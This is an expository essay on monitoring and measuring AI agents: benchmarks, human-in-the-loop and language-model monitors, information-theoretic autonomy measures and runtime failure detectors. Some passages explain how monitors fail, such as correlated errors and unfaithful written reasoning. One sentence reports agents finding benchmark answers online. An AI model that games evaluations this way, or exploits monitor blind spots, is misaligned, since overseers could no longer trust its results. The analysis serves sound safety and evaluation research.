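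An agent's overall success rate combines its ability to detect faults with its ability to repair them. Suppose two agents each face 100 faults, one per task, and a task fails unless its fault is repaired. One agent detects 60 faults, the other detects 90, and each repairs 54 of them. Both succeed 54% of the time, but the first needs to detect more faults, while the second needs to repair more of those it detects.

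*ReliabilityBench* (2026) tests agents under a wider combination of disturbances. It scores reliability as R(k, ε, λ), which covers consistency over k repeated runs, robustness at perturbation strength ε and tolerance of tool failures at level λ. These failures include timeouts, rate limits, partial responses and changes in the structure of a tool's data. The benchmark measures success by comparing the final state of the system, regardless of differences in wording.

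An agent built on ReAct alternates between reasoning and action. Reflexion adds a step in which the agent writes a critique of a failed attempt and uses it in the next one. The agent needs a sign that the attempt failed before it writes the critique, so the critique is part of correcting the failure rather than detecting it. If a test or an error message provides that sign, the agent has corrected itself with outside help.

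Self-correction can also do harm, for the same reason that a metacognitive loop can. Suppose an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks correctly, then redoes every task it rates below 70, which includes 10 of the 20 failures and 30 of the successes. If the second attempt fixes 4 of the failures and spoils 5 of the successes, accuracy falls from 80% to 79%, even though the agent detected half of its errors.

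### A monitoring framework in two layers

Flehmig and colleagues propose a design that lets a person decide how to respond to a problem. The first layer has an out-of-distribution detector for each kind of input the agent receives. An alarm from any detector activates the second layer, which gathers information about how the agent is handling the unfamiliar input. A human operator reviews the output of both layers and lets the agent continue, interrupts it or starts a cautious fallback procedure.

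In their example, an agent watches for leaks while a facility transfers liquid hydrogen fuel. A detector flags an unfamiliar pattern in the pressure readings. The second layer shows the agent's written reasoning: the pattern may precede a leak, and the agent has started a conservative control action. The operator concludes that the agent is adapting correctly and lets it continue.

In the metacognitive loop, the detectors note the anomaly and the operator does most of the assessing and guiding. Little of this is self-monitoring, because the detectors monitor the agent's surroundings rather than its performance or decisions. Some of the techniques the second layer can use are external monitoring, since they read the agent's internal activity from outside, for example by finding patterns in the network that distinguish reliable from unreliable behaviour. The agent's written reasoning comes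 closest to self-monitoring, because in it the agent gives an account of its own decisions. But the account goes to the operator, and the design doesn't require the agent to use it.

Written reasoning is also doubtful evidence, because Flehmig and colleagues warn that it may sound plausible without reflecting how the model reached its answer. In the hydrogen example, the operator's judgement depends on this kind of text. The control action would be better evidence, because the operator can verify it without trusting the explanation.

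The framework also assumes that the agent achieved a perfect reliability score before deployment, which Flehmig and colleagues acknowledge is impossible in practice for complex agents. It excludes failures of software interfaces and hardware as well. These assumptions leave unfamiliar inputs as the main danger, so it makes sense for such inputs to activate the second layer. But a real agent also makes mistakes on familiar inputs, and those mistakes would never activate it. For example, if an airline agent refunded the wrong amount on an ordinary booking, the error would go unchecked.

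Flehmig and colleagues present the framework as a conceptual blueprint and leave experiments to future work. They limit it to situations where an operator has time to deliberate. In the hydrogen example, this limit is acceptable only because the agent has already taken a cautious step on its own.

### Monitors with the same flaws

Replacing the operator with a second language model would make monitoring faster, but the second model might make the same errors as the agent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* warns that such monitors inherit the limitations of the agents they supervise, so each monitor may need a monitor of its own. The severity of the problem depends on how much the two models' errors overlap.

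A monitor's accuracy is not enough to judge it by, because it doesn't show how many of the agent's mistakes the monitor catches. Suppose an agent gets 100 of 1,000 tasks wrong, and its monitor misjudges 100 of the 1,000 results. If the two kinds of error are independent, the monitor misses about 10 of the agent's mistakes and raises about 90 false alarms. If the monitor fails on exactly the same tasks as the agent, it misses all 100 mistakes and raises no false alarms, which makes it worthless even though it is right 90% of the time in both cases. A developer therefore has to test the monitor on the agent's actual mistakes.

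An agent that rates its own work is especially prone to this problem because the same model reviews the same record. If it misread a date during the task, it may well misread it again during the review. This could explain the weak discrimination scores, but so could too little training in judging individual tasks. The Princeton group suggests that customers' replies in τ-bench may give agents clues about whether they have succeeded. If that is why discrimination has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, the improvement comes from evidence that the agent did not produce itself.

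The older monitors described earlier had some of this independence. On the grid, the metacognitive loop compared rewards by simple arithmetic, so a bad policy could not distort the comparison, although it could limit which rewards the loop received. A language-model agent can have a similar check. On τ-bench, incorrect charges and refunds are the most common rule violation. A short program could block any refund larger than the price paid, no matter how the agent arrived at it, but would not catch a refund to the wrong customer. The Princeton group likewise notes that fixed rules can offer formal guarantees but cover few new kinds of failure. It also suggests tracking signals such as sudden changes in how often an agent calls its tools, but has not yet tested whether they predict failures.

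External monitors have flaws too, and the Princeton group had to correct several in its own study. Some agents had found the GAIA answers online, so the group blocked the websites that hosted them. Faulty answer keys in τ-bench had made some agents look overconfident, because an agent that correctly reported solving a task could still be marked wrong. When the group removed the affected tasks, predictability improved for almost every model.

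The preprint's measure of consistency was also wrong. *New Paper*, AI as Normal Technology's summary of the preprint, reported scores for consistent outcomes of 30% to 75%. The formula gave zero to every task with mixed results, even if the agent succeeded in four runs out of five. The corrected formula gives such a task 0.36. Four outside readers independently alerted the group to the mistake.

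## Information-theoretic measures of autonomy

Success rates and confidence ratings don't show how far an agent's next step depends on its internal state and how far on its surroundings. Two hospital meal robots might reach the right ward every time, one by remembering the route and the other by following signs on the wall, and their scores would be identical until someone removed the signs. *Autonomy: An Information Theoretic Perspective* (Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues, 2008) proposed a way to measure this difference in bits. The paper described its proposal as tentative and remarked that quantitative measures of autonomy were surprisingly rare.

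### Agent and environment as one process

The framework tracks the agent's internal state, S, and the environment's state, E, in discrete time steps. The two interact through observations and actions, as in reinforcement learning. Each observation depends only on E, and each action depends only on S. Together, S and E form a Markov chain, so the probabilities for the next pair of states depend only on the present pair.

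Biehl and Polani (2017), in *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, identify an agent's perceptions by grouping all environment states that have the same effect on the agent's next state, whatever its present state. Each group counts as one perception. A thermostat that reacts only to whether a room is below 20 degrees has the same perception at 5 and 15 degrees, and a different one at 25 degrees.

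All the measures below use the probability of each combination of S, E and the agent's next state, S′. Ingel and colleagues obtain these probabilities from the fraction of time each combination occupies in a long run.

### When the environment drives the agent

Some agents cannot influence their environment at all, such as a weather station. For these, Bertschinger and colleagues measure autonomy as

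A₀ = I(S′; S | E)

This is the information that the agent's present state gives about its next state to an observer who already knows the environment's state. Written with entropies, it becomes

A₀ = H(S′ | E) − H(S′ | S, E)

The first term is the uncertainty about the agent's next state when only the environment is known. Biehl and Polani call it non-heteronomy, because a value above zero means that the environment does not fully determine the agent. This term isn't enough by itself, since an agent that flipped a coin at every step would get the highest possible value. The second term corrects for this by subtracting the uncertainty that remains once the agent's present state is also known. For a one-bit coin flipper, both terms are 1 bit and A₀ is 0. An agent scores high only if its next state is hard to predict from the environment alone but easy to predict once its present state is also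 known.

The original measure can also condition on earlier states of the environment, while A₀ uses only the present state. The choice matters for agents with memory. Suppose a robot stores the last two readings of a lamp that somebody switches at random. Its next state will contain the lamp's present reading, which is known from E, and the previous reading, which only the robot's memory holds. A₀ is therefore 1 bit. Conditioning on the lamp's previous state as well lowers the measure to 0, because everything in the robot's memory came from the lamp.

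Bertschinger (2009), in a research summary with the same title, reports that autonomy and memory are closely related in simple systems. The robot with the lamp shows that some of this memory may be only a record of the environment. Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, asks whether such records should count towards autonomy. Ingel and colleagues use only A₀, so these records can count towards autonomy in their results.

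### When the agent drives the environment

Conditioning on the environment gives the wrong answer if the agent controls it. Suppose an agent alternates between two states, 0 and 1, and its action sets a lamp to show, one step later, the state it was in. An observer who sees the lamp can work out the agent's present state and predict the next one. A₀ is therefore 0, even though the lamp only records what the agent did. For an agent with full control over its environment, Bertschinger and colleagues leave the environment out:

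A* = I(S′; S)

This measures how well the agent's present state predicts its next one, whatever the reason. In the lamp example, it is 1 bit.

### Closure without isolation

The third measure builds on the information flow from the environment into the agent, I(S′; E | S). This is the information the environment's state adds about the agent's next state once the agent's present state is known. If the flow is zero, the agent is informationally closed. Loosely speaking, an observer can then describe the agent without referring to its environment (*Towards designing artificial universes for artificial agents under interaction closure*, 2014). Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues add in *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014) that closure does not require causal independence. The environment may influence the agent at every step, as long as the agent's present state already predicts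 that influence.

An agent can also be closed for the trivial reason that it has nothing to do with its environment. Non-trivial informational closure, or NTIC, separates the two cases by subtracting the flow from everything that the environment reveals about the agent's next state:

NTIC = I(S′; E) − I(S′; E | S)

Ingel and colleagues interpret a positive value as the extent to which the agent models regularities in its environment.

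NTIC is also the difference between the two autonomy measures. The total information that S and E give about S′ is the same in whichever order one adds it up:

I(S′; S, E) = I(S′; S) + I(S′; E | S) = I(S′; E) + I(S′; S | E)

Rearranging the terms gives NTIC = A* − A₀. Krakauer and colleagues treat A* and A₀ as two ways of assigning credit. A* assigns the agent everything its state can predict and the environment the remainder. A₀ reverses the order, so the agent receives only what remains after the environment is credited.

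Albantakis warns that a high NTIC does not guarantee a low flow from the environment. Suppose a robot has two bits of memory. One is synchronized with a light that alternates between on and off, and the other copies a light that changes at random. The environment contains 2 bits of information about the robot's next state, and the flow is 1 bit, so NTIC, the difference, is 1 bit. A robot with only the first memory bit would have the same NTIC and no flow.

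### Unique, shared and synergistic information

The order of counting matters because S and E may overlap in what they reveal, or may reveal something only in combination. Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, divides the total into four parts:

- unique(S), which only the agent's state provides
- unique(E), which only the environment's state provides
- shared information, which either state provides without the other
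- synergistic information, which requires both states together

The parts add up as follows:

I(S′; S, E) = unique(S) + unique(E) + shared + synergistic

I(S′; S) = unique(S) + shared

I(S′; E) = unique(E) + shared

The middle equation is already A*. Subtracting the last equation from the first gives A₀, and subtracting A₀ from A* gives NTIC:

A* = shared + unique(S)

A₀ = synergistic + unique(S)

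NTIC = shared − synergistic

Both autonomy measures therefore include the information that only the agent's state provides, but one also includes the shared information and the other the synergistic information.

Three equations relate the four unknown parts, so a researcher has to define one part separately to calculate the others. Researchers have proposed competing definitions. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (Harder, Salge and Polani, 2012) defines shared information through projections in the space of probability distributions. Ingel and colleagues got similar results with two other definitions and note that the field still lacks a unifying one. The 2020 version of *The Information Theory of Individuality* also describes the choice of definition as disputed.

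The choice doesn't affect A₀, A* or NTIC, but it can change the parts considerably. Suppose a robot charges for the next hour if it is working now and a charger is free, and otherwise works. A charger is free in half of the hours, at random. The robot works two thirds of the time, and A₀ is 0.46 bits, A* is 0.25 bits and NTIC is −0.21 bits. The three equations allow the shared part to be anything from 0 to 0.25 bits, and unique(S) is 0.25 bits minus the shared part.

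### Four one-bit agents

Four agents, each with one bit of memory, show how the measures behave. The mirror copies an environment that shows 0 or 1 at random. The clock ignores the same kind of environment and alternates between 0 and 1. The tracker alternates in step with an environment that also alternates. The flipping agent, from the earlier discussion of mutual information, sets its next state to the exclusive-or of its current state and a random input (1 if exactly one of them is 1).

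| Agent | Environment | I(S′; E) | Flow from E | A₀ | A* | NTIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Random | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clock | Random | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tracker | Alternating | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Exclusive-or | Random | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

For each agent, S and E together provide exactly 1 bit of information about the next state. For the mirror this bit is unique to the environment, and for the clock it is unique to the agent. The tracker's bit is shared, since either state is enough to predict the next one. The exclusive-or agent's bit is synergistic, since neither state predicts anything without the other. The dispute over definitions does not affect these results, because any other division that satisfies the equations has a negative part.

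The clock and the tracker repeat the same two steps forever. Their values in the table apply to an observer who looks at a random moment. An observer who knows how the clock started can calculate its state at step 1,000 with certainty, so for that observer its entropy at that step is 0. Ingel and colleagues list such periodic behaviour as a limitation on interpreting the measures.

The measures differ on which agent is the most autonomous. A₀ ranks the clock and the exclusive-or agent first, A* ranks the clock and the tracker first, and NTIC ranks the tracker alone first. In *Autonomy: What Is It?*, the introduction to the journal issue that contained the 2008 measures, Boden (2008) warned that the issue's clarifications of autonomy might not be consistent with each other. These rankings show inconsistency even among measures from one framework.

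Under Bertschinger and colleagues' conditions, A₀ is the appropriate measure if none of the four agents influences its environment. Oddly, A₀ gives the tracker, whose state always matches its surroundings, the same score as the mirror. The clock does nothing useful but gets the highest possible score on both autonomy measures, because none of the formulas here includes a goal or a reward.

An NTIC of zero is equally ambiguous, since the mirror and the clock both have it for opposite reasons. *Community First Theory*, which concerns cells in a collective, argues that zero flow is neither necessary nor sufficient for genuine autonomy. It proposes instead that the surroundings should carry information about the cell's next state while NTIC stays near zero. The mirror meets both conditions exactly, even though its environment completely determines its behavior.

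Predicting the exclusive-or agent's next state requires both its own present state and the environment's, so it is unclear whether the synergistic bit should count as autonomy. Bertschinger and colleagues state that A₀ works well only without synergy of this kind. Ingel and colleagues suggest that unique(S) might be a better measure, because autonomy seems to be more about information that only the agent has, though they leave the question open. Using unique(S) would lower the exclusive-or agent's score to 0 but leave the clock's at 1. It would also make the score depend on the disputed definitions, as with the charging robot.

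Synergy has also caused confusion about how to interpret NTIC. Krakauer and colleagues wrote in 2014 that NTIC should be high when an individual and its environment have complex synergistic relationships. But their formula makes it low in such cases, as with the exclusive-or agent, whose NTIC is −1. The 2020 version defines NTIC as shared minus synergistic information, and interprets a large value as a sign that the system has inherited more information about the environment than it has to obtain through continuing interaction.

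### Who gets credit for an effect

The table does not specify how the tracker stays in step with the environment, and at least two mechanisms would work. A follower sets its next state to the opposite of the environment's current state. A timekeeper starts in step with the environment and then flips its own state at every step, without any input from the environment. Both match an alternating environment perfectly, as does the agent that controls a lamp. The recorded states give all three the same scores, (0, 1, 1) on A₀, A* and NTIC, even though the environment drives the follower and has no effect on the timekeeper, while the lamp agent controls its environment.

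The follower and the timekeeper tolerate different perturbations. If the environment repeats a symbol once and then resumes alternating, the follower is wrong for only one step, while the timekeeper stays out of step permanently. If their sensors start giving false readings, the follower is wrong at every step, while the timekeeper is unaffected. These measures therefore cannot predict which of the two disturbances an agent will tolerate.

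For cases where a researcher knows how agent and environment influence each other, Bertschinger and colleagues define a causal version of their measure. As Albantakis explains, to calculate the causal A*, the researcher sets the agent's states by hand, with the same frequencies as in normal operation. If the researcher sets the timekeeper's bit, its next state is always the opposite, so its causal A* is 1 bit. Setting the follower's bit has no effect on its next state, so its causal A* is 0. Intervention does not settle the case of the exclusive-or agent, because the effect of changing its bit depends on the input. Bertschinger and colleagues accept that in such cases the result cannot be attributed to the agent or the environment alone.

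The observed scores also change with the environment. In a random environment, the follower scores (0, 0, 0), like the mirror, although its rule is the same. The 2020 version of *The Information Theory of Individuality* finds a weaker form of this effect with two coupled binary units. When the system depends strongly on a random environment, the flow from the environment is high. When the environment has memory, the same dependence produces a high A*, while A₀ and the flow are both low. Albantakis concludes that such values are not intrinsic properties of an agent, because they depend on the test environment.

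### Where the agent ends

All these calculations assume that somebody has already distinguished the agent from its environment. Bertschinger and colleagues call this distinction "seemingly innocent" and count it among the problems their analysis exposed.

Suppose a robot delivers meals to two wards and keeps its plan on a whiteboard. On each trip it reads its next ward from the board and replaces the note with the name of the ward it is not serving now. It therefore serves ward A twice, then ward B twice, and so on. If the whiteboard counts as part of the environment, the robot scores 0 on all three measures, like the mirror, because the board always determines its next ward. If the whiteboard counts as part of the agent, the robot's behaviour is the same, but A₀ and A* are both 2 bits because the robot and its board go through a fixed cycle of four states.

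One response is to use the measures themselves to find the boundary. Krakauer and colleagues suggest adding variables to the system step by step. If autonomy rises and the flow from the remaining environment falls, they take this as evidence that the larger system captures more of the individual. The whiteboard passes this test, since the flow falls from 1 bit to 0. But if we add the random input to the mirror, A* also rises from 0 to 1 bit and the flow falls from 1 bit to 0. The test would therefore count the input as part of the mirror, although the mirror only copies it.

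A₀ and A* never fall when the system grows, so the whole world always scores at least as high as any part of it. The 2020 version concludes that the measures cannot locate a precise boundary without a penalty for size. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* describes a stricter criterion: adding anything more to the system must make its future harder to predict. This requires a score that can fall, and the authors caution that the resulting boundary may not match the natural one. A search for the boundary also has many possible divisions to consider. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* gives 2ⁿ − 2 ways to divide n variables into a system and an environment, which is 1,022 for ten variables and over a billion for thirty.

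Some agents have no fixed set of variables. Bertschinger and colleagues tested their measure on examples including gliders from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to the state of their neighbours. A glider is a small pattern of switched-on cells that travels diagonally across the grid. If a researcher defines the agent as a fixed block of cells, the glider soon leaves that block, and the measure then describes empty grid. Biehl and Polani therefore argue for defining such agents as patterns that extend through space and time.

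### What an agent could calculate about itself

A running agent could estimate A* from a log of its own states. A₀ and NTIC also require the environment's actual state, which the agent cannot look up. Albantakis uses the agent's sensor readings instead, but this can change the result. For example, a timekeeper without a sensor has an A₀ of 0 in an alternating environment, because the environment's state reveals the timekeeper's next state. With no sensor readings to use, the timekeeper would calculate an A₀ of 1 bit and an NTIC of 0 instead of 1, which would indicate that it is fully autonomous and has no model of its surroundings.

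The amount of data needed also grows quickly with the size of the agent's state and observation. A one-bit agent with a one-bit observation has eight combinations of present state, observation and next state. With ten bits for each, there are more than a billion, and the agent would have to keep its policy unchanged while it counted how often each occurred. The causal version is even harder for an agent to measure on itself, because it would have to overwrite its own memory at random while it worked.

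## What the autonomy measures show in trained agents

Ingel and colleagues avoided most of these difficulties by measuring small agents from outside, in simulations where they could look up the environment's state and pause the learning. They asked how the measures change as an agent learns, and whether unique(S) predicts how well the agent copes with false observations.

### Freezing, counting and decomposing

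Ingel and colleagues freeze the policy and work out how often each combination of states occurs in the long run. In their first experiment, they know all the transition probabilities, so they can calculate these frequencies exactly. In the second, they run the frozen agent and count how often each combination occurs. The frequencies give A₀, A* and NTIC directly, and a separate program splits them into unique, shared and synergistic information.

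The definition of unique information used here comes from decision theory. Suppose Alice sees only the agent's present state, Bob sees only the environment's, and both bet on the agent's next state. The agent's state has unique information if Alice can do better than Bob on at least one bet.

### Food in the corners

The first agent moves on a 5-by-5 grid where food can appear in any corner. The agent earns 10 points for reaching the food and loses 1 for each move, but it can also stay where it is. At each step, uneaten food disappears with probability d, which Ingel and colleagues set to either 0.04 or 0.1. They trained the agent by policy iteration, which alternates between calculating the value of each situation under the current policy and improving the policy, until the policy is optimal.

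The best policy depends on d. Suppose the food is in the opposite corner, eight moves away, and the agent stops if the food disappears. When d is 0.04, the food has a 0.96⁸ = 0.72 chance of lasting long enough, so the trip earns 7.2 points on average and loses 7.0. When d is 0.1, it earns 4.3 and loses 5.7. The agent therefore learns to go after all food when d is 0.04, but only nearby food when d is 0.1.

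This agent has no memory, so Ingel and colleagues had to define an internal state for it. They chose the set of corners the agent is heading for. To find this set, they held the food in place, ran the frozen policy, and recorded which corners the agent could end up in.

As the policy improved, shared information and NTIC rose, but A₀ and A* fell. A* is the sum of shared information and unique(S), so unique(S) must have fallen by more than shared information rose. With d at 0.04, unique(S) ended at zero.

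A smaller example, which is not from the paper, shows how a better agent can score as less autonomous. Food lies in one of two corners. At each step, the food stays where it is with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves to the other corner. One agent alternates between the corners, and another goes to wherever it last saw the food.

| Agent | Finds food | Shared | unique(S) | A₀ | A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
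| Patroller | 50% of steps | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Follower | 90% of steps | 0.53 | 0 | 0 | 0.53 |

The patroller's last destination fully determines its next one, while the food determines where the follower goes. The follower's last and next destinations still share some information, because the food usually stays put and the last destination is a good clue to the next. Ingel and colleagues explain their own result similarly, suggesting that an optimal policy is more restrictive and a worse one leaves more room for autonomy.

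Their discussion describes a different trend, in which the autonomy measures rise through most of training and fall at the end. Each description could be right for a different part of training. An agent moves at random when training starts, so it can end up in any of the four corners. Its state is therefore always the same set of four corners, so by the published definition every measure starts at zero and has to rise before it can fall.

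The choice of internal state has a large effect on these scores. Ingel and colleagues first used the agent's location, but found the results hard to interpret because location served as both a position and an internal state. The randomly moving agent would have an A* of more than 2 bits with location as the internal state, because it can move only one square at a time, but its A* is zero when destination is used instead.

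Destination has a different problem, because the calculation uses the food's present location. If the agent always goes after food, its "internal state" is the food's corner whenever there is food, so shared information will be high whatever happens inside the agent. Ingel and colleagues partly recognise this. They interpret a rising NTIC here as agreement between the agent's destination and the food, although it would normally suggest that an agent has internalised its environment.

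The agent's starting position can also affect A*. Suppose an early policy keeps the agent in whichever corner it starts in. A* is zero if the agent always starts in the same corner, because its state never varies, but 2 bits if it is equally likely to start in any of the four corners. In the experiment, random starts changed the scores considerably during the first half of training, and Ingel and colleagues think the fixed start better describes the agent's behaviour.

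### A pattern that is sometimes hidden

The second agent has a real memory. It has to reproduce the endlessly repeating pattern 2, 1, 1. With probability h, the environment hides a whole repetition, and the agent sees 0 at all three steps. A correct symbol earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 0.9. Always answering 1 is right two thirds of the time, but to do better on hidden repetitions, the agent has to keep track of its position in the pattern.

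The agent is a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the values an ordinary Q-learner would keep in a table. Its memory is an LSTM layer of 32 units, which carries values from one step to the next. Ingel and colleagues tested 11 values of h from 0 to 1 and trained 30 agents for each, starting from different random settings. Every 100 training steps, they froze the agent and ran it for 20 episodes of 30 steps. They sorted its memory values into 15 equal-width bins and estimated the measures from the resulting 600 steps.

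The correlation between shared information and success was −0.07 at h = 0.1, 0.33 at h = 0.5 and 0.92 at h = 0.9. This makes sense because an agent at low h can usually see the pattern and only has to copy it, while an agent at high h rarely sees the pattern and succeeds only if its memory tracks it. However, each correlation combines measurements from all of training, and shared information and success may both rise because training progresses. Even a correlation of 0.92 therefore doesn't mean that we could use shared information to identify the better of two fully trained agents.

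The first version of Ingel and colleagues' paper suggested using shared information as a general measure of success. According to the peer-review record, a reviewer asked why anyone would need this when success can be measured directly. Ingel and colleagues replaced the suggestion with the idea of monitoring an agent's strategy. The published paper adds that the measures might reveal learning in complex environments before the reward improves, but neither experiment tests this.

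At the end of training, A₀ was a small part of the total information about the agent's next memory state when h was 0.5 or less, and the dominant part when h was higher. Ingel and colleagues therefore consider the higher-h agents, which rarely saw the pattern, more autonomous. But A₀ itself fell as h rose, so these agents are less autonomous when judged by A₀ in bits rather than by its share of the total. The share grew only because the total fell faster, as when 1.5 bits out of 4 become 1.2 bits out of 2.

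A more basic problem with using A₀ here is that it would be zero for an ideal memory. Such a memory would contain only the agent's position in the pattern, which takes log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. The environment's state also includes the position, even when the pattern is hidden, so all 1.58 bits are shared, and both A₀ and unique(S) are zero. In this task, unique(S) therefore measures the part of the memory that the agent doesn't need, such as how long ago the pattern was last visible.

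### False observations and a changed pattern

Ingel and colleagues next tested whether unique(S), measured under normal conditions, predicts success under perturbation. They swapped each visible symbol for the other one with probability 0.2. They hypothesized that an agent relying on its memory would be robust to this noise. The table gives the correlations and the share of all observations that the noise changes, which is 0.2 × (1 − h).

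| h | Shared information and normal success | Observations changed by the noise | unique(S) and success under noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.07 | 18% | −0.13 |
| 0.2 | −0.11 | 16% | −0.28 |
| 0.3 | −0.10 | 14% | −0.29 |
| 0.4 | 0.10 | 12% | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 10% | −0.12 |
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 8% | −0.06 |
| 0.7 | 0.78 | 6% | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 4% | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 2% | 0.36 |

Six of the nine correlations in the last column are negative, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. The highest, 0.36, accounts for only 13% of the variation in success. According to the paper's abstract, terms of the decomposition correlate strongly with both reward and behaviour under perturbation, but this is accurate only for reward at high values of h.

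The positive correlations also occur where the noise is rarest. Under noise, an agent that copies every visible symbol and remembers the pattern perfectly when it is hidden gets 82% of symbols right at h = 0.1 and 98% at h = 0.9. An agent that relied entirely on a perfect memory would get 100% right in both cases, so memory could add 18 percentage points at h = 0.1, where the correlation is negative, but only 2 at h = 0.9. The correlation of 0.36 probably reflects how well the agents had learned the task overall more than how well they tolerated noise. Comparing unique(S) with the drop in each agent's success would have been a better test.

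In a second test, Ingel and colleagues replaced the pattern with 2, 2, 2. Most agents copied the new pattern when they could see it and produced the old one when they couldn't. The old pattern matches the new one at one step in three, so this strategy gets 93% of symbols right at h = 0.1 but only 40% at h = 0.9. The researchers expected the information measures to have no interesting relation to success in this test, and they found none.

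This result may also explain the weak correlations under noise. If most agents copy whatever symbol they see, they will also copy false symbols, so they will differ little in the kind of robustness that unique(S) was supposed to predict.

Shared information may be a better candidate. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues that shared, or redundant, information provides robustness because more than one signal carries it, while synergistic information provides efficiency. If so, an agent whose memory and observations both indicate the next symbol could lose one source and continue with the other. It would also need a policy that stops relying on a false source, which the agents that copied every visible symbol apparently lacked. Ingel and colleagues don't report how shared information relates to success under noise.

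### Limits of the 2022 study

The frozen agents could not recover by learning, so the noise test measures only invariance. They could still have adapted to the new pattern by remembering the last visible repetition. Most did not, perhaps because the pattern never changed during training, so they had no reason to learn to do this.

No agent in the study monitors itself. Ingel and colleagues calculate the measures from the environment's true state, including the position in the pattern when the agent sees only zeros. The claim that perturbation tolerance requires self-monitoring was a late addition to the paper. In the second round of review, they added references on perturbation tolerance and autonomy after a reviewer still could not see how the work helped with central problems in reinforcement learning. The experiments were already complete, so they weren't designed to test that claim.

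Both tasks are tiny, and Ingel and colleagues called the pattern task a toy example in their reply to the reviewers. Even so, 600 steps per measurement is a small sample for the 1,350 possible combinations of 15 memory states, 15 next states and 6 environment states. If the memory were pure noise, spread evenly over the bins, with h at 0.5, the true A₀ would be zero, but an estimate from 600 steps would average about 1.4 bits, because chance coincidences look like structure. The error is smaller for a memory that uses only a few of the bins.

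The same reviewer warned about estimating mutual information from simple counts. Ingel and colleagues replied that the estimates are guaranteed to converge when the number of bins is fixed. That guarantee applies as the amount of data grows without limit, so it doesn't ensure that estimates from 600 steps are accurate. The paper also doesn't explain how the values of 32 memory units become one of 15 states. The scale on its plots of unique(S) runs to 6 bits, although a variable with 15 values can carry at most 3.9. This may be because the analysis binned each unit separately, which would create far more combinations and make the estimates less reliable.

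Ingel and colleagues list as a limitation that the information-theoretic framework doesn't quite match standard reinforcement learning, where an observation can depend directly on the last action and reaches the agent at a slightly different moment. They don't mention that their warning about periodic behaviour also applies to their own second environment, where the position in the pattern repeats every three steps. They also had to use bins because they had no convenient way to decompose information between high-dimensional continuous variables.

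In larger tasks, an agent may also store its memory in its environment, as the meal robot does with its whiteboard. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) compared agents with and without internal memory in a task that required remembering a cue. Mid-task changes to the parts of the environment that might hold this information disrupted the agent without internal memory. The paper concludes that without such interventions, an observer cannot rule out that a successful agent stores its memory in its surroundings.

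*Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) reports that Q-learners and deep Q-networks use features of their environment, such as a visible path, as a substitute for internal capacity, without being designed to do so. A low unique(S) could therefore come from an agent that uses no memory or from one that stores its memory in the environment. The pattern task avoids this ambiguity because the agent's actions don't affect the environment.

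### Later measures for larger agents

Some technical obstacles have shrunk since 2022. *Partial Information Decomposition for Continuous Variables based on Shared Exclusions* (2023) presents a decomposition for continuous variables and a way to estimate it, which could remove the need for bins. Other researchers have applied information decomposition inside trained networks. *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that causal emergence, a related property of reinforcement learners' internal representations, predicts their final reward. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) uses decomposition to study large language models. Both papers describe how parts of a network relate to each other, not how the agent relates to its environment.

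Ingel and colleagues suggest using terms from the decomposition as rewards during training. *Mutual Information State Intrinsic Control* (2021) set a precedent by rewarding an agent for mutual information between its own state and the state of its surroundings. Agents can train on this reward first and then on a task. Rewarding A₀ or unique(S) would be riskier, because an agent could get the highest score by behaving like the one-bit clock.

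Two systems from 2026 calculate related quantities while an agent is running. *Tri-Info* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that monitors robots whose neural networks turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements. The detector estimates three quantities over the most recent steps: the entropy of the robot's actions, the mutual information between successive actions, and the information that a change in the robot's state gives about the action that produced it. The second resembles A*, but uses actions instead of internal states.

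The three quantities change in different ways when a robot fails. If the robot freezes, the entropy of its actions falls sharply, and if it drifts off erratically, the entropy rises sharply. If it moves as though holding an object it failed to grasp, the link between its actions and the changes in its state weakens. In all three cases, successive actions predict each other less well. Entropy that is too high can be as bad a sign as entropy that is too low, so a detector has to learn the normal course of each signal instead of treating higher values as better.

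Yang and colleagues tested six models in simulation and on real robots. Their failure detector scored 83% on the kinds of robot and task it had trained on, compared with 82% for the best existing detector. These scores average the accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing gives 50%. The advantage was larger after a change of model, where their detector scored 90% and three detectors that rely on a particular network's internal activity fell to 50%. On a simulated insertion task, however, none of the detector's three signals scored above 57% by itself. The detector also has to learn from labelled successes and failures, and it only predicts failure; it doesn't help the robot recover.

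Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026), in *The Informational Cost of Agency*, come closer to a test of perturbation tolerance. They monitored 21 agents with frozen policies that control HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Their measure, bipredictability, uses the agent's observation O, its action A and the next observation O′:

P = I(O, A; O′) / (H(O) + H(A) + H(O′))

P is the information that the observation and action give about what follows, as a fraction of the total uncertainty in all three. P cannot exceed 0.5, and the trained agents averaged 0.33. Hafez and colleagues attribute the gap to the burden of responding to observations. But an agent that ignored its observations could get the same score. For example, if the observation and action are independent coin flips and the next observation is their exclusive-or, P is 1/3.

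Each agent went through eight kinds of perturbation, for a total of 168 trials. The monitor raised an alarm if P or any of three related quantities moved more than three standard deviations from its normal level. It detected 89.3% of the perturbations, compared with 44.0% for a monitor that applied the same threshold to the reward. Its median delay was 42 measurement windows, against 184 for the reward monitor.

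These figures depend heavily on false alarms, because the information monitor has four signals that can cross the threshold and the reward monitor has one. If all the signals were independent and normally distributed, chance alone would trigger the information monitor after a median of 64 windows and the reward monitor after 256. These estimates are rough because real windows overlap and the four signals are related, but a fair comparison would still require setting both monitors to the same false-alarm rate.

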